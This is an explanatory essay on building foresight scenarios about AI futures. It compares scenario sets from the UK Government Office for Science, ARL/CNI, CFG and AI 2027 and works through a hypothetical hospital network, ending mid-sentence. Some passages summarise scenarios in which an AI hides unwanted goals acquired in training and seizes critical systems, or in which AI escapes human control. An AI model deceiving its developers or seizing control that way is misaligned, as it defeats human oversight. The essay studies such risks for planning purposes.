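# Building scenarios of AI futures: how extreme, how plausible and how prescriptive they should be

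## What a foresight scenario is, and the three rules in dispute

A foresight scenario is a structured account of one way the future could unfold, written to inform decisions. Governments, companies and research bodies use scenarios when they must commit money or staff for years ahead and cannot forecast the conditions they will meet. Artificial intelligence has become a common subject of scenarios. Nobody can say with confidence how capable AI systems will be in 2035, who will control them or how much work they will take over, yet ministries, hospitals and universities have to plan for that year. Many of them use a scenario set, which is a group of contrasting scenarios meant to be used together.

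Suppose a ministry that pays disability benefits must decide now how many caseworkers to train for 2035. The decision depends heavily on two very uncertain factors: whether AI systems will judge claims as reliably as trained staff, and whether claimants and courts will accept a machine's judgement. Foresight practitioners call such factors critical uncertainties. The two-by-two method crosses two of them to give four scenarios. With more than two, the ministry can use morphological analysis, which means listing all the combinations and removing the inconsistent ones. Each scenario leads to an end state, the world it describes at its final date. The ministry then checks how its training plan performs in each scenario (a stress test) and chooses signposts, observable events or measures that show which scenario the world is moving towards, such as the share of machine decisions that tribunals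 overturn.

Two more terms matter for the disputes over how to write scenarios. The ministry's response is what it does about the conditions in a scenario, including the training plan. The valence of a development or end state is how good or bad it is, and for whom. A system that settles claims in a day is good for most claimants and bad for the caseworkers it replaces.

A forecast, unlike a scenario, states what its author expects, often with a probability, and events can prove it wrong. The two are easy to confuse because forecasters also use the word "scenario". In *Seven Sure-fire Ways to Do Scenario Planning Badly*, Ramirez, Lang and Peterson (2021) complain that some forecasters run a model with one input, such as inflation or the cost of carbon, set high, medium and low, and then call the three results scenarios. They argue that a scenario changes the context in which the model or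 the organisation has to work. For the ministry, "machines will handle 30, 40 or 50 per cent of claims" is one forecast with a margin of error. A world in which the courts forbid machine judgements is another scenario, and the model that produced the percentages would be no use there.

### Possible, plausible, probable and preferred futures

Foresight writers classify ideas about the future by how they relate to present knowledge and to people's wishes. *The Futures Cone, use and history* (Voros, 2017) defines a possible future as one that might happen, but only with knowledge that nobody has yet. A plausible future could happen given our current understanding of physics and social processes. A probable future is likely, usually because current trends lead to it. A preferable or preferred future is one that somebody thinks should happen.

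The benefits ministry shows the difference. It is possible that in 2035 an AI system will measure a claimant's pain from a brain scan and settle the claim immediately, though nobody yet knows how to measure pain reliably enough for this. It is plausible that AI systems will decide nearly every claim from medical records and that staff will hear only appeals. This would require a change in the law and better versions of the kinds of systems that already exist. Someone who extends current trends might call it probable that AI systems will draft the decisions and caseworkers will sign them. The preferred future depends on who is asked. A finance minister may want AI systems to decide claims, a caseworkers' union may want caseworkers to sign decisions drafted by AI, and a claimant may want a person to hear every case.

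Voros treats all these classes as subjective judgements that people make in the present, so an idea can move from one class to another. His standard example is the Apollo 11 Moon landing, which moved through most of them, from ridiculous to accomplished fact. He also lets the preferred class overlap with all the others, since people can wish for the default future as easily as for an outlandish one.

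Plausibility is a judgement that a scenario could happen given what is known, not an estimate of how likely it is. Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight unit, asks in its training manual for a causal pathway that is reasonable and defensible, even when it leads to an unlikely development. How to test for plausibility and whether scenarios should be given probabilities are separate questions.

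The usual picture of these classes is a cone lying on its side, with the present at its tip. Voros traces it to a list of four classes by Henchey in 1978, to the "cone of plausibility" that Charles Taylor drew in 1990, and to a diagram by Hancock and Bezold in 1994. Two North American bodies, the Association of Research Libraries (ARL) and the Coalition for Networked Information (CNI), adapted the 1994 diagram for a planning toolkit on AI. The ARL/CNI version looks roughly like this:

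```

A foresight scenario describes one way the future could develop from the present. A set of scenarios starts from the same present and follows diverging paths, some leading to more extreme futures than others. The three rules in dispute concern how extreme, how plausible and how prescriptive scenarios should be.

Extreme -

           ------------- time ------------>  Future
```

In Voros's scheme, distance from the centre line stands for how far an idea strays from what people now expect, and a wonderful or terrible future can sit at any distance. The ARL/CNI drawing adds plus and minus signs, so the same distance also stands for how good or bad the future is. A reader of that drawing can easily conclude that very good and very bad futures are improbable because of how good or bad they are, which nothing in the definitions supports. The UK Government Office for Science's *A brief guide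 to Futures thinking and foresight* prints a cone without plus or minus signs, which opens from a star marked "Present" onto six circles marked "Multiple Futures".

### From RAND to Shell

Scenario planning grew out of military systems analysis after the Second World War. Its acknowledged father is Herman Kahn, a physicist who worked from 1947 to 1961 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. According to *Scenario Planning and Nanotechnological Futures* (Farber and Lakhtakia, 2008), analysts were used to assigning probabilities to outcomes and picking the option with the best expected result, but Kahn knew the limits of that mathematics. In *On Thermonuclear War* he worked through how a nuclear war might come about and what would follow. Later, in *The Year 2000*, he and Anthony Wiener defined scenarios as "hypothetical sequences of events" that draw attention to causes and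 decision points. A scenario was meant to show how a situation might arise step by step, and what an actor could do at each step to prevent it, divert it or help it along.

Critics already objected that scenarios could lose touch with reality and mislead people. Kahn replied that this was a fault of particular scenarios, not of the method. He added that even an unrealistic scenario could help a discussion, if only by letting people see that it was unrealistic.

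The oil company Shell turned the method into a business planning tool. Under its older system, the Unified Planning Machinery, Shell planned six years ahead and assumed what its planner Pierre Wack called "more of the same". In the mid-1960s, an exercise that looked ahead to 2000 led Shell to doubt that the oil market would stay predictable. The scenarios that followed were meant to change how managers thought the world worked. Wack also separated uncertainties from predetermined elements, which have in effect already happened and belong in every scenario of a set. For example, once heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper Ganges, floods will reach the towns downstream within days. A predetermined element for the benefits ministry is that everybody who will be over 60 in 2035 is alive today.

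Futures Garden's *Scenario Planning* reports that Peter Schwartz, who led Shell's scenario team in the 1980s, founded the consultancy Global Business Network in 1987 and brought Shell's approach to other organisations. It also describes a French school, *la prospective*, which emphasises stakeholder analysis, and a third approach that assigned likelihoods to the elements of a scenario. The Shell approach has had the widest influence on public manuals. Policy Horizons Canada describes many current methods as variations on the Shell approach's matrix of two critical uncertainties.

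### Predictive, exploratory and prescriptive scenarios

Börjeson, Höjer and colleagues (2006), in *Scenario types and techniques*, sort scenarios by what the user needs to know. Predictive scenarios describe what their writers think is most likely to happen, exploratory scenarios describe what could happen, and prescriptive scenarios describe what their writers think should be done to reach a given target. The literature usually calls this last kind "normative", or sometimes "visionary", a synonym that Goeminne and Mutombo give in *The field of scenarios*.

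Börjeson and colleagues count predictions as scenarios because many practitioners do, though they admit that Kahn and Wiener would have rejected the usage. They also allow that one study can contain several kinds of scenario. Van Notten and colleagues (2003) likewise find hybrids common. Their typology treats whether a scenario includes norms as a separate question from whether it works forwards from the present or backwards from a chosen future (backcasting).

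FoAM's *scenario methods* lists two subtypes for each of the three kinds of scenario. Exploratory scenarios can be "external", which vary only what the user cannot control, or "strategic", which also vary what the user does. An instruction to "explore what could happen" does not specify which subtype to write.

The main AI cases cover all three kinds, and most are exploratory:

- The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) contains five scenarios for the UK, which the office (GO-Science for short) drew up in 2023 for that year's AI Safety Summit and published in 2025.
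- Its successor, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), also has five, which run from a slowdown in AI progress to a take-off in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- The ARL/CNI set of June 2024 describes four worlds of 2035 for research libraries, from "Democratized and Socially Integrated AI" to "Autonomous AI".
- The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) published five scenarios for policymakers in 2025, several of them with more than one ending.
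- *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, is predictive: a detailed account of rapid AI progress that splits into two alternative endings, "Race" and "Slowdown".
- *AI 2040: Plan A*, from the same group, is the prescriptive case, built around a plan, as its title indicates.

### The three rules

Advice on writing scenarios often includes three rules, and the AI sets do not all follow them.

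One rule is that scenarios should avoid apocalypse and utopia, but the published wordings are softer. The ARL/CNI toolkit calls for scenarios that "stretch our thinking without drifting into fantasy". Policy Horizons Canada builds its scenario sets from four standard storylines, and in the one for decline things get worse "without necessarily being catastrophic", so catastrophe is allowed but not required. The Lincoln Institute of Land Policy's *Looking Ahead* requires only that a scenario could really occur, however unlikely it is, and distinguishes scenarios from utopian planning on that basis.

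One reason given for the rule is that debates swing between the two extremes and neglect the large space between them. Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, calls this "the half pipe of doom", a phrase borrowed from the biologist Drew Endy, and asks for more work on that space. Another reason is that people tend not to believe specific stories. According to a forum post, *Musings on Scenario Forecasting and AI*, people who hear one specific story of an AI disaster call it implausible or name the step at which humans would simply have stopped it. The post adds that specific stories of success are just as easy to refute. CFG did not follow the rule, and included one scenario that ends with a war over Taiwan and another in which AI systems escape human control.

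Another rule is that each scenario should mix good and bad developments. The ARL/CNI toolkit comes closest to stating it, by presenting the positives and negatives of every scenario. GO-Science lists "Balanced" among the principles of its 2026 set, meaning that the scenarios explore both risks and opportunities, but a set could satisfy that with one cheerful scenario and one grim one. Mixing matters because scenarios graded from bad to good vary in only one way. The Lincoln Institute similarly says that audiences tend to read a set of three scenarios as different degrees of a single dimension. Even so, three of Policy Horizons Canada's four storylines (muddling through, incremental progress and incremental decline) differ in whether things get better or worse.

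Under the remaining rule, a scenario describes conditions and leaves out what the organisation should do about them. GO-Science is explicit about this. It wrote its 2023 scenarios "policy off", with no new UK government policies to shape AI, and calls the 2026 set "Independent of policy", so that the scenarios can be used as a stress test. Ramirez and colleagues argue more generally that scenarios assess what might happen whatever the organisation wants, while strategy consists of its own choices, and that anyone who confuses the two can no longer test one against the other. If the ministry's scenario for 2035 already includes well-trained caseworkers, it cannot help the ministry decide whether to train them. The ARL/CNI set nevertheless describes how libraries respond in each of its worlds.

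What counts as the user's own response depends on who is using the scenarios. New AI regulation is a choice for the British government but an outside condition for a British hospital, so a set of scenarios that leaves regulation out to suit the government has a gap for the hospital.

All three rules fit exploratory scenarios best. If authors think catastrophe is the most likely outcome, leaving it out of a predictive scenario, or adding good news for balance, would misreport their forecast. A predictive scenario also has to include what its authors expect governments and companies to do, including those that will read it. A prescriptive scenario is meant to recommend something, so it may have good reason to end in a world its authors would be glad to live in.

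## Choosing the uncertainties and reducing them to a few scenarios

Nine yes-or-no questions about AI give 512 possible futures, and few organisations can plan for more than four or five. To narrow them down, scenario writers usually fix the decision and the date, list the factors that could affect the decision, and keep those that are both important and uncertain. Then they combine the possible outcomes, remove inconsistent combinations and choose a few contrasting ones. Each step depends on judgements that others could make differently.

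### The decision, the date and the factors

A hypothetical hospital network illustrates the steps on a small scale. It must decide how many radiographers and medical secretaries to train, and whether to sign a long contract with a single AI supplier. People who start training now will be working in 2031, and the contract would still be in force, so 2031 is a sensible date for the scenarios. A later date, such as 2045, would add uncertainties that don't affect either decision.

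The research-library scenarios also started from a question: how to "enable the full potential of AI" in research and knowledge. It came out of interviews and focus groups (ARL/CNI, 2024), and participants refined the wording at the start of the scenario workshop. The organisers defined "we" so that a department, a single library or the whole community could ask the question. The question assumes that AI's potential ought to be enabled, which makes it a poor starting point for a library still deciding whether to use AI at all. ARL/CNI (2024) set the scenarios in 2035, about ten years ahead, to push members beyond conventional wisdom.

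The Government Office for Science set its 2026 scenarios in the year 2030 but did not build them around a single decision. It wrote them for every policy area in government and kept them deliberately broad, so it encourages each policy team to work out what they would mean for its own field. A department that skips this step will be testing its plans against scenarios that contain little about its work.

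The hospital network's first list might have thirty factors on it. It can strike out the ageing of the local population, which matters a lot but is largely settled already, and the price of office software, which is uncertain but hardly matters. Suppose that three survive:

- whether AI in hospitals only assists clinicians or also acts alone, for example by reading a scan and issuing the result without a clinician's signature;
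- whether few or many suppliers sell such systems;
- whether AI displaces few or many staff across the country's hospitals.

The displacement factor has to refer to the whole country, because how many of its own staff the network lays off is its response, not an outside condition.

CFG worked on a larger scale. It began with 25 parameters, though its tables name only 22, and kept nine. It listed parameters that could change a major decision, for instance by redirecting billions in AI investment. It then kept those that were in the middle of the causal chain and as independent of each other as possible. CFG dropped ten as too far "upstream". A public backlash, for example, matters mostly because it makes an international agreement more likely, and the agreement was already on the list. It dropped three more as "downstream" because they follow from the others. None of these criteria measures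 uncertainty directly. One of the upstream parameters was the US presidential election of November 2024, which stopped being uncertain three months into the project.

CFG classed job loss as a downstream parameter, reasoning that it depends largely on how autonomous AI systems are. GO-Science treated labour displacement as part of adoption in 2023, but made it a separate critical uncertainty in 2026 to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with what AI does to jobs. Two of the resulting scenarios, "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", score 3 out of 5 on capability. In Augmented Growth, law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep humans involved in most tasks, and displacement scores 2. In Transformation Economy, most firms automate the jobs that people can do remotely, and displacement scores 4. GO-Science's approach is better for anyone making decisions about staff,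 because equally capable AI leads to very different training needs in the two scenarios.

### Crossing two uncertainties

The simplest way to combine uncertainties is the two-by-two method, which crosses two of them and gives each of the four combinations a scenario. ARL/CNI used it after consulting more than 300 members through focus groups, workshops and interviews. Its first uncertainty is whether society designs AI with foresight and responsibility ("anticipative") or does so only to a limited extent. The second is whether society adapts to AI extensively or only to a limited extent. Leading members of a task force of librarians settled on the four scenarios, named "Democratizing AI", "Technocratic AI", "Divisive AI" and "Autonomous AI" in the May 2024 edition.

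Two axes give four scenarios, one per corner, which are easy to remember and to draw on a whiteboard. That helps when hundreds of people have to use them. But everything else then has to follow the two axes. ARL/CNI list 17 further topics, which they also call critical uncertainties, including digital literacy, the workforce and AI's environmental impact. Each scenario sets all 17 to fit its corner, so a library worried mainly about its workforce cannot use the scenarios to see what would happen if one corner's workforce were combined with another's technology.

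Working with only two axes also tempts people to pack several things into one. ARL/CNI's "adaptation" covers both how much AI society adopts and how well society copes with change. Those can come apart, and in Divisive AI they do: people adopt AI hastily and the results are bad. From the definition alone it is hard to tell which end of the axis that world belongs to. Splitting the axis would cure the problem, but then there would be three axes and eight combinations. (Both of ARL/CNI's axes also run from a worse end to a better one, which limits how good and bad developments can mix.)

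The hospital network could build its scenarios by crossing AI autonomy with the number of suppliers, and let the writers decide how many staff are displaced in each. The writers would probably assume high displacement wherever AI acts alone, because the two seem to go together. The scenarios would then leave out a future in which AI acts alone and most staff keep their jobs, which is one of the most interesting possibilities for the network's training plan.

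### Combining more than two

Morphological analysis keeps all three uncertainties. With two outcomes each, they give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. Analysts usually check pairs of outcomes for inconsistencies, because one inconsistent pair rules out every combination that contains it. This saves more work as the number of uncertainties grows. Nine uncertainties with two outcomes each have 144 pairs to check, compared with 512 complete combinations.

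The hospital network's pairing of high displacement with AI that only assists looks wrong. If a clinician still has to check and sign everything, it is hard to see how hospitals could manage with far fewer clinicians. Excluding this pairing removes two combinations, one with few suppliers and one with many, and leaves six.

The Government Office for Science followed the same procedure in 2023 with five uncertainties: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. It gave each an axis with two plausible but extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. It then tested each outcome against every other and discarded 19 combinations as implausible or incoherent. From the remaining 13, experts voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative. The exercise drew on more than 70 experts, but the office admitted that it had worked quickly to be ready for the summit and might have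 missed some evidence or perspectives.

For 2026, GO-Science used six uncertainties and scored each from 1 to 5. The extremes alone would give 64 combinations, and the full scales would give 15,625. That is too many to inspect one by one, so finer scales require more judgement about which combinations to turn into scenarios. How extreme the scenarios can be depends instead on what the end points of the scales represent.

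One of the 2026 GO-Science scenarios, "Open Frontier", is awkward for the hospital network because it is close to the pairing that the network has just excluded. AI capability scores 1, the lowest mark, and the systems still need occasional human intervention and cannot finish open-ended tasks. Yet labour displacement scores 3, and firms in technology, finance and professional services lay off junior staff and some middle managers. The match is not exact, because the scenario's systems often have "significant access and autonomy", whereas the network's assistants have none.

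So the network has to argue for excluding the two combinations. An assistant can displace people without ever acting alone. If AI drafts every radiology report and a radiologist can check three times as many in a day, a hospital may need far fewer radiologists. The network could answer that demand for scans tends to grow when they get cheaper, and that Open Frontier itself limits the effect on unemployment in health. That answer is reasonable for radiologists and nurses but much weaker for medical secretaries, because AI could handle their letters and appointments with one person supervising work that many do now. If half of the training budget goes on secretaries, the network should put the two combinations back.

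### From 512 combinations to 210

CFG's nine core parameters are all yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI speeds up the whole process of AI research and development at least threefold ("automated AI R&D"), or whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the US, the EU and China, have signed a binding agreement that restricts the most powerful models. Two outcomes for each of nine parameters make 2⁹ = 512 combinations. CFG then removed combinations that it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and it published four exclusions. It gave no count of what was left, but the arithmetic is simple:

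| Exclusion | Combinations left |
|---|---|
| None | 512 |
| No automated AI R&D, with either unsolved alignment or an escalating US–China race | 320 |
| A clear front-runner, a narrow US lead over China and no international agreement | 280 |
| Powerful open-weight models, with guardrails that fail to prevent large-scale misuse | 210 |

The row that leaves 320 combines two exclusions, because both involve automated AI R&D and some combinations break both. The three parameters concerned are automated R&D, alignment (whether developers know how to make very capable AI share their goals) and the US–China race. Together they have eight possible patterns. If AI R&D is automated, all four patterns of the other two parameters are allowed. If it is not, the only pattern allowed is alignment solved and no race. That leaves five patterns out of eight, and five-eighths of 512 is 320. Excluding three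 outcomes together removes an eighth of the 320 and leaves 280. Excluding the last pair removes a quarter of the 280 and leaves 210. CFG did not say that these were its only exclusions, so 210 is an upper limit.

Some of CFG's definitions are inconsistent. Its table defines a narrow US lead as less than a year over China, but its explanation of the exclusion describes the same parameter as a lead of at least a year. Only the table's definition justifies the exclusion, since an American developer cannot be a year ahead of everyone and less than a year ahead of China. CFG's reasoning also contradicts its coding for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. CFG explained that it wanted to leave out worlds in which such models exist *without* large-scale misuse, because misuse matters more for policy. But the pairing it listed for removal has failed guardrails, so the exclusion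 removes the worlds with misuse. The published scenarios followed the reasoning. In the ending called "Decentralised mayhem", a research collective breaks the safeguards on an open-weight model and a wave of automated hacking follows.

The alignment exclusion has a similar problem. CFG argued that alignment is a less critical concern if AI research is not automated. Taken literally, its coding removes the worlds without automated AI research in which alignment is unsolved and keeps those in which it is solved. It would be better to merge the two, since the difference between them hardly matters. Correcting these slips would not change the total, because each correction removes or merges as many combinations as the original coding removes. It would change which worlds remain, so anybody reusing the method would need to fix the slips first.

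The exclusions also raise the share of combinations that include automated AI R&D, from half of the original 512 to 168 of the remaining 210, or 80 per cent. This increase results from which pairs CFG removed and is not evidence of how likely automated research is. If CFG had picked its scenarios at random from the remaining combinations, most of the scenarios would have been about very fast progress.

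CFG also kept an odd pairing in 84 of the 210 combinations, where AI can triple the speed of AI research but cannot reliably carry out tasks of more than five steps that are common in low-to-average-paying jobs. Someone might defend this pairing because AI progress is uneven, but it looks at least as strange as the pairings CFG rejected. CFG may have dealt with it later, when it grouped the remaining combinations.

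CFG's reasons for removing combinations also matter, because they differ. It excluded a US–China race without automated research because it thought governments would not treat AI as a top security priority without the gains from such research, which new evidence could show is wrong. It left out harmless open-weight models to keep the number of scenarios manageable, and said this was not because they were unlikely. A ministry deciding whether to build its services on open-weight models needs to consider that scenario, and has no reason to accept the exclusion.

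### Choosing a contrasting few

A consistent combination is not always worth a scenario. Four slightly different versions of the same future would pass every pairwise check, but users would learn very little from them. In their review of scenario practice in *Polyscene*, Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) give the usual requirement that scenarios should differ in structure and that a reader should be able to trace each one to a different combination of outcomes.

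CFG met this requirement by grouping variants. It began with world states it considered indispensable, such as a US–China contest in which AI research is automated, the American lead is small and no treaty exists. It then checked whether changing another parameter, such as the availability of open-weight models, would change the story's implications for decisions. If not, it merged that variant into another scenario. This produced about ten narratives, roughly the number CFG had expected its readers to be able to handle.

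CFG changed the set again after about 20 outside experts reviewed the drafts. It had assumed that its Arms Race scenario would end in acute conflict. Some reviewers thought a long standoff between rival blocs was more realistic, so CFG wrote both endings. It also added a less centralised ending to its Take-off scenario because of the success of Chinese open-weight developers such as DeepSeek. The published version, CFG's *The future of AI*, has five scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off), each with two endings. CFG introduces them with just two variables, fast or gradual progress and centralised or decentralised development, apparently because the nine parameters that helped it build the set were too many for explaining it.

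The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) relied on a vote to choose its uncertainties in 2023. Voting is quick and draws on more knowledge than one team has, but a vote alone does not explain why eight of the 13 candidates were rejected. It can also leave an unintended gap. The 2026 scenarios generally assume that more capable AI leads to more adoption: adoption scores 1 and 3 in the two scenarios with slow progress, and 4 and 5 in the two with continued progress. GO-Science acknowledges that very capable AI could coexist with low adoption if law, culture or limited access held it back. Hospitals are one of the likelier places for this to happen, because they have licensing rules and cautious patients.

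The hospital network has six combinations to choose from and wants four. It could start by making sure that every pair of outcomes that survived the exclusion appears somewhere. There are eleven such pairs, and no choice of four combinations contains them all, but this one contains ten:

| Scenario | What AI does | Suppliers | Staff displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vendor Tools | Assists | Few | Low |
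| Open Tools | Assists | Many | Low |
| Shared Wards | Acts alone | Many | Low |
| Automated Wards | Acts alone | Few | High |

The network left out the combination of many suppliers and high displacement. This combination matters less to the network than few suppliers and high displacement, because a hospital that has lost its radiographers and then falls out with its only supplier has nobody to read the scans. However, Shared Wards and Automated Wards differ in both suppliers and displacement, so if the training plan works in one and fails in the other, the network cannot immediately tell which factor made the difference. It could find out by testing the plan against one of the two omitted combinations.

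### Following one path to two endings

Scenario writers can also skip the combinations. For *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) wrote the period up to mid-2025, then each following period until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and repeated the process. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out how events might unfold, and on comments from more than 100 people. After finishing the ending in which the AI race continues, they wrote a more hopeful branch from roughly the same premises.

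Writing out a single path is a good way to find out whether a story works as a sequence of causes, because the writers have to supply every step. A two-by-two can include a future in which AI acts alone in 2031 without explaining how that came about. Writers who have worked through a single path report that it made them notice questions and connections they had missed. Readers can also object to a particular month or decision, which is harder to do with one quadrant of a two-by-two.

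*AI 2027* has two endings, but it assumes a single speed of progress until they diverge. It also says that AI's advance during 2027, from an able research engineer to something better than all humans at all tasks, could plausibly go up to about five times slower or faster. Neither ending explores the slower case, so a hospital network that tested its training plan against both would not learn how the plan would fare if AI remained an assistant. This is acceptable in a forecast, but it makes the two endings a poor scenario set for anyone with different uncertainties.

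CFG's set falls in between, because some of its scenarios share their opening chapters and split at a particular event. In the Plateau scenario, a leading company bets on one enormous training run in 2027. If the run disappoints, investors leave and a calmer "bright winter" follows. If it succeeds, rivals copy the breakthrough, an open-weight version escapes its safeguards and the result is the Decentralised mayhem scenario. Readers can therefore see which event to watch for.

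CFG consulted Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, among other experts, and took some of its upper limits on computing power from that scenario. If both projects describe a similar race between the US and China, their agreement is weaker evidence for such a race than it would be if the two groups had worked separately.

### Which structure fits

The choice depends mainly on how many uncertainties really matter to the decision, and on how many people have to use the result.

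| Structure | Case | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-by-two | ARL/CNI | Two uncertainties dominate, and many non-specialists need to share the result | Other factors are tied to the two axes |
| Morphological analysis and a vote | GO-Science | Several uncertainties matter, and users have different concerns | The exclusions and the vote can hide the reasons for a gap |
| Morphological analysis, then branching stories | CFG | Users need both a range of futures and the events that separate them | Slow, and the result may drift from the original combinations |
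| One path with a late branch | *AI 2027* | The writers want to examine a causal sequence or state a forecast | Little coverage of other premises |

Morphological analysis suits the hospital network, which has three uncertainties and must persuade a single board. The eight combinations fit on one sheet of paper. If the network decided, as CFG did, that displacement follows from autonomy, only two uncertainties would remain and a two-by-two matrix would be enough. An organisation with more time could add short branching histories after choosing its four worlds. CFG's project ran from August 2024 to April 2025, longer than many planning cycles allow.

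A single path is most useful to the network for checking one of the four scenarios. Somebody could try to write Automated Wards month by month and see whether regulators, courts and suppliers could all move fast enough for it to happen by 2031.

### Enumerating combinations by machine

Computers can do some of this work, since much of it is mechanical. An older method, cross-impact balance, scores how strongly each outcome promotes or hinders every other and keeps the combinations whose scores are consistent. Like morphological analysis, it produces end states without explaining how the world reached them. Abdelwahed and colleagues tried to supply that explanation with Polyscene, a program that searches for sequences of events. They object that workshops consider only a few factors, bring in the biases of whoever attends, and are too much trouble to repeat whenever conditions change.

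An analyst gives the program Polyscene a starting situation and a list of possible events, each with the conditions it requires and the changes it makes. The analyst also names the drivers, the factors whose final values distinguish one scenario from another, and limits the number of events in a sequence. Polyscene then looks for every combination of final driver values that an acceptable sequence of events can reach within that limit, and returns one sequence for each combination.

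In a simplified version of Shell's position in 1972, the two drivers are whether the oil producers' cartel stays united and whether war breaks out in the Middle East, which gives four possible outcomes. With a limit of three events, Polyscene returns two scenarios. In one, war breaks out, the United States resupplies Israel and the cartel imposes an embargo. In the other, the cartel splits and economic growth continues. The program omits a united cartel without war because Shell already expected it, and every scenario must challenge expectations. It omits a divided cartel with war because no acceptable sequence of three events leads there, although a sequence of four does. A combination can therefore be consistent but impossible to reach by the end date, which pairwise checks cannot detect.

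The larger test used six countries: China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. They form 15 pairs, and each pair can be at war or not, which makes 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations. Starting from the situation on 1 January 2021 and allowing five events, Polyscene reached eight of these combinations. Five pairs were at war in at least one of the eight scenarios. Three of those pairs fought by January 2026 (Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, Iran and the United States), and none of the other ten did.

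The paper presents this result as an illustration, not as a separate test. It was published in 2026, when anyone choosing six countries to study already knew which of them had fought each other. It also used a looser standard for counting wars that happened than for deciding which pairs began at war. A pair began at war only if at least 280 uses of force were reported in each direction within a week, but a two-day exchange of strikes counted as a war that had happened. The reduction from 32,768 to eight depends heavily on the limit of five events. With a limit of seven, the program found 11 outcomes. One of these, in which Russia was fighting Ukraine while Iran fought the United States, happened in June 2025 but was missing from the five-event set.

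Polyscene can only combine events that somebody has put into the model. In a second study, of shipping routes, it could not reproduce Maersk's use of rail to move cargo across Panama during the 2024 drought, because the list of events contained no railway. Abdelwahed and colleagues also found the list much easier to write for conflicts, where a standard classification of events already existed, than for supply chains, where they had to assemble one from five sources. They have not applied the program to AI, which would require writing such a list for a field where the important events may have no precedent.

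The hospital network would face its old disagreement again when choosing events for Polyscene. The program can reach a world where AI only assists and many staff lose their jobs only if the analyst includes an event in which hospitals let one secretary supervise the work of ten AI assistants. The program would be quick to rerun when a regulator changed its rules, but people would still have to decide whether to include that event.

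## Deciding how far towards catastrophe and utopia to go

The hospital network is still treating patients even in Automated Wards, the harshest of its four scenarios. It could have written a much worse scenario, such as AI systems taking over the power grid, or a much better one, such as AI curing most diseases. Practitioners disagree about whether a scenario set should include such worlds, partly because they use "extreme" to mean three different things.

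### Three meanings of "extreme"

A scenario can give individual critical uncertainties extreme values and still describe a fairly ordinary world. In Slow Burn, one of the 2026 scenarios from the Government Office for Science, capability, adoption and labour displacement all have the lowest score of 1 out of 5. AI writes nearly all computer code, the AI market has fallen and mostly recovered without causing a recession, and few people outside the most exposed sectors have lost their jobs.

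A scenario can end in catastrophe or utopia without extreme technology. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) describes how people could gradually lose control even if every AI system did what its user wanted. Competition would push companies and governments to hand over one decision after another to AI, until people had no real part in the economy or politics.

A scenario can also consist entirely of good developments or entirely of bad ones. Laissez-Faire AI, one of the four ARL/CNI scenarios, is almost entirely bad. Regulators fail, misinformation spreads, trust in governments and technology companies collapses, and research libraries lose money and autonomy. It is not a catastrophe, though, because universities still teach and libraries still open.

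GO-Science's Take-Off scenario is extreme in some of these ways but not others. Four of its six uncertainties are at the end of their scales, with capability and displacement scored 5 and security and global cooperation scored 1. Its end state is close to a catastrophe. But its outcomes are mixed, because AI also compresses decades of scientific breakthroughs into a few years and economic growth returns to post-war boom levels. An editor who wanted to "avoid extremes" could reasonably delete Slow Burn, Laissez-Faire AI or Take-Off, depending on what they meant by "extreme".

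### The case for leaving extremes out

If one scenario ends with the collapse of civilisation, the hospital network's board may treat the other three as fantasy too. There is some evidence that extreme outcomes are hard to make believable. In *Scenario Planning: A Tool for Strategic Thinking*, Schoemaker (1995) reports his earlier finding that people who had to give reasons for extreme outcomes sometimes narrowed their ranges of estimates, because they didn't believe their own reasons. Someone who expected wages to rise by between 1 and 6 per cent might try to explain a 10 per cent rise, find the explanation silly, and settle on 2 to 5 per cent.

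This is awkward for scenario writers, who usually make an extreme outcome credible by explaining how it came about. But those people were explaining outcomes to themselves, so experiments on alarming stories are a better guide to how readers react.

Disbelief is also a poor test of what can happen. Schoemaker opens his article with Billy Mitchell, an American general who suggested that aircraft could sink battleships with bombs. The Secretary of War, Newton Baker, thought this so absurd that he offered to stand on the bridge of a ship while Mitchell tried to sink it. In 1921 Mitchell's aircraft sank a captured German battleship in a trial.

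Another argument for leaving out extremes is that they tend to come from fiction. Avin warns that novels and films can anchor people to extreme or misleading ideas about AI, and that the popular ones crowd out subtler ideas. He gives several reasons. Writers have to entertain, and extremes are entertaining. Films also need something to show, so AI usually appears as a robot, and audiences hear less about algorithms and networks. Nobody holds novelists accountable for misleading the public about technology.

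A scenario writer should therefore be suspicious of a catastrophe that looks like a film, although an outcome is no less likely for having been filmed. Avin objects to how much attention the extremes get, but he includes the possibility that a superintelligent system with the wrong goals makes the planet uninhabitable. A writer can check a scenario by taking out the robots and the villain and seeing whether a chain of causes is left. Take-Off passes this check. Its AI system picks up unwanted goals during training, hides them, and gains control of critical systems because its developers and governments are racing their rivals and dismiss the warnings.

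The most serious argument against extreme scenarios is that they leave an organisation nothing to plan, because the world has either ended or run out of problems. GO-Science suggests that users begin by asking how their team would meet its objectives in each scenario. That question doesn't help them plan if everyone is dead, or if AI has cured every disease and the hospital network needs no radiographers and no contract.

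This argument applies to the end state but not to the years before it, which Kahn examined for chances to prevent a nuclear war. A health ministry could likewise use a scenario that ends in disaster to decide which hospital systems should never run without a person in charge. The argument is also weaker for utopias than it looks, since what solves one organisation's problems can create another's. Avin's examples of utopian hopes include an end to ageing and death, which would benefit most people but ruin a pension fund that had promised them an income for life.

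How much the argument matters depends on the user. A single hospital network can do almost nothing to stop a superintelligent system, whereas a national government can regulate its developers or negotiate with other countries.

### The case for keeping them

Rare outcomes can carry most of the expected loss, which is the probability of each outcome multiplied by the damage it would do. Suppose that an organisation faces a 95 per cent chance of a mild future and a 5 per cent chance of a severe one:

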